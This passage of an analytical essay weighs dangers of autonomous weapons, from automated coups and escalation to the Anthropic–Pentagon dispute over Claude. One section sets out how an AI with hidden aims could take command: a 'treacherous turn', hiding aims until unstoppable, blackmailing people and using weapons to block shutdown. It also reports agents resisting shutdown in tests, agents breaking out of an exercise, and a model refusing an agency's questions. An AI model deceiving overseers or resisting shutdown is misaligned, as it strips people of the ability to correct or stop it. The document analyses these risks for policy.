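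This makes a coup with today's weapons unlikely, but the objection gets weaker as AI takes over other work. The people who remain may also find it harder to refuse because, unlike a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd, a technician charging batteries in a warehouse may not know where the drones are going. The danger is greatest in countries where soldiers would refuse to attack civilians, since a dictator with a willing army gains less from replacing it.

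A regime with an automated security force could also last longer. Many past dictatorships fell when their security forces stopped obeying, and a ruler with an automated force might never face such disobedience. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies a stable totalitarian government that nobody can remove as an existential risk, meaning one from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

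Before this could happen, one group would need central control over a large share of a country's weapons, and those weapons would have to operate in cities for weeks with few people maintaining them. Some of these capabilities exist. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a survey that found at least 14 types of loitering munition whose specifications suggested they could follow and attack individual people. The volunteer group that modifies Russia's commercial drones already distributes its software from central servers. There appears to be no public case of a government using autonomous weapons to put down a protest.

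The proposal to keep soldiers alongside the machines makes more sense here than as a way to discourage foreign wars. A soldier who is present can refuse an unlawful order, or at least tell others about it. A government could also divide control of the weapons among several institutions, so that no single office could launch them all or change their software.

### An AI that takes command

The fourth danger is that an AI with aims of its own gains control of automated forces. This scenario requires more assumptions than the others. The AI would have to be much more capable than today's systems and pursue something that people did not want. Armies would have to give it command of their weapons, or connect those weapons to networks it could break into. It would have to hide its aims until people could no longer stop it, and then use or threaten force to keep them from shutting it down.

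Grey and Segerie call this deception a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well in training and shows different priorities once it is capable enough. If this happened, a long record of obedience in exercises would be poor evidence of loyalty, because a deceptive system would have the same record as a loyal one.

A human coup could make an AI takeover easier. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. The plotters would also have removed the officers and officials who might have stopped an AI with aims of its own. This is a good reason not to treat the two dangers as separate, although it applies only if the AI has such aims.

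Dubber and Lazar criticize AI safety researchers for not showing how the harm would happen, and the same criticism applies to the idea of a military takeover. Saying that "the AI takes control of the army" doesn't explain how it would deal with encrypted radio links, separate national systems, the crews who load the weapons, and the supply of fuel and ammunition.

An AI might not need weapons, and trying to capture an army could even be a poor strategy, because the attempt would alert everyone. It could instead attack the computers that run power and water systems, or persuade, pay or blackmail people to act for it. But destroying the electricity supply would also shut down the data centres the AI runs on, unless it had its own protected supply. To survive, it would need much of the economy to keep working, and today that takes millions of people.

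Weapons would therefore matter to the AI mainly as protection. If people discovered what it was doing and tried to cut its power, a force under its control could stop them. An army that had kept its weapons under separate human control could still act against it.

Dubber and Lazar describe a nearer route to losing control, in which a government deliberately builds the dangerous system. It might want a "cyber dead hand", software that attacks an enemy's infrastructure if the government's own leaders are killed or cut off. This would appeal most to smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. To be a credible deterrent, the software would have to keep working without its owners, so they would find it hard to call off after a false alarm, even if it had no aims beyond the ones they had given it.

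*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) also questions what "loss of control" means. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. Under this definition, people need to be able to choose and change their goals, and they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of an organisation also need goals that are reasonably compatible with those of the whole.

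Under this definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining it. In a flash war, both governments might want to stop but be unable to act in time. Their control loops would have failed, even though no machine was in charge or had a plan. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause a loss of control, and such losses have been possible for a long time.

Chin and colleagues also separate levels of control. A commander who can't recall a swarm has lost control of that swarm, but the government may still control the war. This distinction helps in judging accidents, because the important question is whether the failure spreads to higher levels. But a definition this broad covers everything from a jammed radio link to the end of human government, so the label alone gives little idea of how bad an event is. Chin and colleagues mention a proposal by Charlotte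 Stix and colleagues to rate a loss of control by its severity and persistence. A drone swarm that attacked its own army would be severe but brief, while software that kept copying itself through power companies' networks could be both severe and persistent.

People could also lose control of AI without violence. Chin and colleagues discuss work by Kulveit and colleagues on "gradual" loss of control, in which governments and companies rely on AI for more and more of their work until people have little influence over the results. The same could happen in an army without any AI rebelling, and while officers were still formally in command. Officers might approve plans they no longer have time to read, and then stop practising planning without the software.

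So far there are only partial signs of the more hostile version. AI agents have resisted shutdown in tests, and hundreds of them broke out of an exercise to attack Hugging Face, but they were trying to finish or pass tasks that people had set. Nobody has publicly shown a system that keeps a hidden aim of its own through many unrelated tasks and waits for a chance to act on it. An AI with such an aim would also need armed forces that could fight for long periods without human help. Armies can track this without settling what an AI might want, by counting the steps from factory to launch that still need a person.

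## Which danger do experts, armed forces and AI companies put first?

The people who build, buy and campaign against autonomous weapons fear different things. Anthropic refused to supply its AI models for such weapons because it judged the models too unreliable. Some campaigners worry more that a government could use accurate weapons to kill civilians deliberately. Many AI researchers worry most about what far more capable systems could do, and some Ukrainians worry that they will lose the war if they hold back from using autonomous weapons.

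### Anthropic's refusal

By early 2026, the Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, under a contract worth up to $200 million. It then demanded the right to use them for "all lawful purposes". Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

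Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to defending democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he considered today's leading models "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and said the necessary guardrails did not exist. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

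*Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) quotes a source close to the company, who said that AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations, which in a weapon could lead to "friendly fire, mission failure or unintended escalation". The source called this a product safety judgment and said Anthropic was not accusing the Pentagon of planning such weapons.

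Amodei's statement gave no error rates, so outsiders can't check how unreliable the models would be at choosing targets. His claim is plausible, since language models have given inconsistent advice in simulated crises and have sometimes resisted shutdown. But it concerns large models such as Claude, not the small recognition programs in today's attack drones. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

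### The Pentagon's reply

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", but he also said no company would dictate how the military made operational decisions (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*).

If neither side wanted the weapons, a written ban should have been easy to agree on. The Pentagon offered new wording, but Anthropic complained that it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*, suggests that the two sides may have meant different things by "autonomous", which seems likely. The Pentagon's directive allows Parnell to count a commander's decision to launch a weapon as human involvement, but Amodei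 would call the same weapon fully autonomous if it then picked its own targets.

The directive itself may also carry less weight than it did. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* says a Pentagon memo in January "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. In April, the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as in force. Both accounts could be right if the memo changed the department's priorities without amending the directive.

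Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had a more practical complaint. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a podcast in which he said he had spent three months giving Anthropic examples of what the military might need. In one, the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said Anthropic offered an exception for that and another for a drone swarm. Michael rejected this approach because he couldn't predict everything the military would need AI for over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

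He is right that armed forces can't negotiate with a supplier every time they face a new threat. But his best examples don't support using AI in every kind of weapon. Besides the missile, he described a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. Both are defences against objects, and armies have run such defences in automatic modes for decades without language models. An attack drone searching a village is a much harder case. The two sides could have exempted a whole class of weapons, such as supervised defences against missiles and drones, which the Pentagon's directive exempts from senior review.

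### What the other companies accepted

Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless lists three "red lines", one of which bars the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI adds that its models will run only in the cloud, with safety checks operated by the company, and not on devices that could be part of a weapon.

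Running the models only in the cloud keeps them out of the drones, but it wouldn't prevent a model from directing drones by radio. The legal protection is weaker. OpenAI says its contract locks in current law on autonomous weapons, so a later change in the law would not loosen the terms. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that OpenAI appears to be wrong.

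Google's deal contains language against using its AI for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Tom's Hardware reports that Google can't veto lawful government decisions and must help change its safety settings if the government asks. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes the language of the OpenAI and xAI deals as similar. More than 580 Google employees had urged the company to refuse the deal, according to The Next Web. Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, so it seems more willing to sell general access to its models than to help build a particular weapon.

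### Where the dispute stands

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts have reached different conclusions about them.

In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of the designations. In the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

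On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains the reasoning. The court asked only whether the defence secretary's decision was reasonable, and held that this law, unlike the first, does not require a hostile motive. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law also required a hostile motive.

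On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

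Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms of service ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two Amodei described. Anthropic's general policy does forbid using its models to design weapons, but the Congressional Research Service cites reports that the company was willing to adapt its policies for the Pentagon.

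Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. Both parties argue that it is unreliable, Anthropic because a model might attack when it shouldn't, and the Pentagon because it might refuse when it should act. Testers would need to measure both errors, because training a model to refuse less often might also make it more willing to carry out a bad attack.

### Weapons that do what their users want

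Help Net Security's opinion article *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* argues that the gravest danger is governments deliberately using autonomous weapons against civilians. It accepts that responsible governments will use them lawfully against military targets. Its main example, the Zaporizhzhia strike, only partly fits the argument because the drone was apparently aiming at a propane tank.

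The evidence from drones that people fly is better. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators had spent months attacking civilians in and around Kherson, killing almost 150 people, and that these murders were crimes against humanity. That is far more people than the Zaporizhzhia drone killed. The Kherson attacks also show that a government can do this without autonomy, so the argument has to be that autonomy would make such attacks larger or easier.

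The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made that argument for years. A few people could launch a million autonomous drones, because the drones don't need pilots. He worked on *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which palm-sized drones hunt down students and politicians. Scharre replied that governments had little reason to mass-produce such drones for killing civilians, and that defenders would adapt, since even wire netting could stop drones that small. Netting can protect a building, but it helps people much less when they have to go outside for food, as residents of Kherson do.

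Human Rights Watch puts more weight on the weapons failing. It argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants or to understand people's intentions, including at protests. It also warns that nobody might be accountable for deaths they cause, and that biased software could disproportionately harm people of colour, women and people with disabilities. Better software could reduce some of these errors, but not deliberate attacks.

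### Escalation and more capable AI

Simmons-Edler and colleagues put strategic instability first, but others rank advanced AI higher. In 2023, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't mention autonomous weapons.

Amodei can worry about extinction and refuse a contract because of friendly fire without contradicting himself. The contract concerned what the Pentagon could do with existing models, so the relevant question was how reliable those models were at the time.

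In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents. About 73 percent thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. The respondents were experts in AI rather than war, and the wording could double the answer, which suggests that many had no firm estimate. The researchers didn't ask them to compare these dangers with drones attacking their own side.

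### The cost of holding back

Some Ukrainians treat too little autonomy as the greater danger. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, who later became defence minister, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". In 2024 he told the New York Times that Ukraine needed "maximum automation" to win. Manufacturers such as Kokhanovskyy want autonomy for the same military reasons, and also for a commercial one.

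Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He also called keeping a human in the loop nonsensical, because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. The experiments on automation bias partly support him, but the weakness of human checks is also a reason to improve them.

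These statements don't show that more people would die from refusing autonomy than from its errors. Last-mile autonomy already provides much of the benefit of AI guidance, so the case for full autonomy depends only on what it would add.

Suppose a Ukrainian unit sends out 1,000 drones, and jamming prevents the pilots from choosing targets for 200 of them. If a person must approve each target, those 200 are wasted. If the drones can choose their own targets, perhaps 100 hit the enemy. If every ten of those hits save one Ukrainian life, autonomy saves ten lives. If two of the 200 drones instead hit Ukrainian soldiers or civilians, and each kills two people, they kill four people. At five such strikes, or 2.5 percent of the 200 drones, the deaths equal the lives saved.

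These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published the real ones. Autonomy could turn out to be the better choice around an empty treeline and the worse one near a village. Arkin's more hopeful view of machines would strengthen the Ukrainian argument, but only for weapons that have passed demanding tests.

Ukraine's government has not fully accepted the argument either, since it has kept its rule on human verification and was open to a protocol at the Geneva talks.

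### Does a huge but unlikely harm come first?

People who put catastrophic dangers first often compare expected deaths. Suppose mistakes by autonomous weapons kill 3,000 people by 2030. A war or AI takeover that killed 10 million people would have the same expected toll if its probability were about 1 in 3,300. Many people who worry about these catastrophes think they are much more likely than that.

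The calculation is correct, but it relies on a probability that nobody can measure. If the true figure were 1 in 300,000, the expected toll would be about 33 deaths, and mistaken attacks would rank far higher. Past wars provide little evidence for choosing between those figures.

But we can't treat a probability as zero just because it is hard to estimate. A software error has never started a nuclear war, yet governments are right to spend money preventing such a war. A sensible compromise is to give more weight to catastrophes whose steps people can describe and check. Those steps are easier to describe and check for an automated exchange of fire between two navies in a narrow strait than for an AI taking over every army.

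### Which danger can people reduce now?

Armies can already do a lot to prevent mistaken attacks, for instance with better tests and built-in limits, but nobody knows how to test whether a much more capable AI has a hidden aim. This is a good reason to spend money on preventing today's failures, even if later ones matter more.

The comparison also depends on the size of each remaining problem. If better testing halved the 3,000 deaths in the example, it would save 1,500 lives. Reducing the probability of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people from 1 percent to 0.99 percent would save 1,000 on average. A tiny improvement in the larger problem can therefore save a similar number of lives to a big improvement in the smaller one, although an army could confirm only the effect of better testing.

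Some later dangers may also be easiest to reduce early. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had deployed them widely, but banned anti-personnel mines only after decades of use, and several major powers have not joined that ban. Blinding lasers were much less useful than autonomous drones are, so the comparison may make an early ban on such drones look too easy. But it will probably be easier to keep software out of nuclear launch decisions, or to divide control of a swarm among several institutions, before armies have made plans that depend on doing otherwise.

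### Does attention to one danger take from the other?

In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about catastrophic risks from AI made participants more worried about those risks but not less worried about immediate harms. They were testing a claim critics often make, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing.

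That is good evidence about public opinion, but specialists' time is more limited than public concern. The Pentagon's shrunken testing office has less time for one danger when it works on another, and diplomats drafting an agreement have to decide which clauses to fight for. Attention to distant dangers could therefore crowd out their work on present ones, although nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

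### Do rules for today's failures help later?

The conflict matters less if the same rule addresses several dangers, but the overlap varies a lot.

| Measure | Mistaken attacks | Deliberate attacks on civilians | Runaway escalation | An AI that takes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing | Reduces them | No help | Little help | Little help if the AI behaves well in tests |
| A person approves each attack | Reduces them | Helps if that person can refuse | Slows it | Helps unless the AI deceives the person |
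| Limits on time and area | Puts fewer people at risk | Little help, because the attacker sets them | Helps keep attacks local | Helps if the AI can't change them |
| A separate abort control | Can stop repeated errors | Little help | Helps if both sides use it | Helps if the AI can't reach it |

Requiring a person's approval helps with more dangers than any other measure. Testing is essential for reducing mistakes, but it could make other dangers worse, because a reliable weapon is also more useful to a dictator.

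Amodei based his refusal on the unreliability of current models. That reason would lose much of its force once models became accurate and the guardrails existed. By then, models might also be capable enough to make escalation, repression or loss of control more serious. A rule intended to last would require another justification, such as the need to keep people who can refuse an unlawful order.

### Disagreements about facts and values

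Several of these disputes are about facts. Anthropic and the Pentagon could put Claude and trained soldiers through the same scenarios and compare how often each attacks the wrong target or refuses a lawful order. They could also publish the contract language to show what each side demanded. Ukraine could compare casualties in units that use different levels of autonomy, although units in different places would be hard to compare fairly. The probability of a catastrophe is also a question of fact, but no test can answer it yet.

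Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same evidence. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues that a company may decline the government's business but shouldn't keep a private veto once its product is part of military systems.

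Amodei agrees that the department makes military decisions and that it may choose another supplier. Despite the insults, the two sides now disagree only about whether a company can sell a product to the armed forces for some lawful uses and withhold it for others. Elected officials are accountable to voters in a way that companies are not, which is a strong reason to let officials decide how to fight, but a weaker reason to force a company to sell a weapon component that it considers unsafe. Congress could take the decision away from both the department and the company by limiting autonomous weapons by law.

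People also disagree about whose deaths should count most. A Ukrainian commander may accept some risk to civilians to save soldiers, while a rights group may reject that trade-off even if it reduces total deaths. Someone who cares equally about people not yet born will give extinction far more weight than someone whose first duty is to the soldiers under their command.
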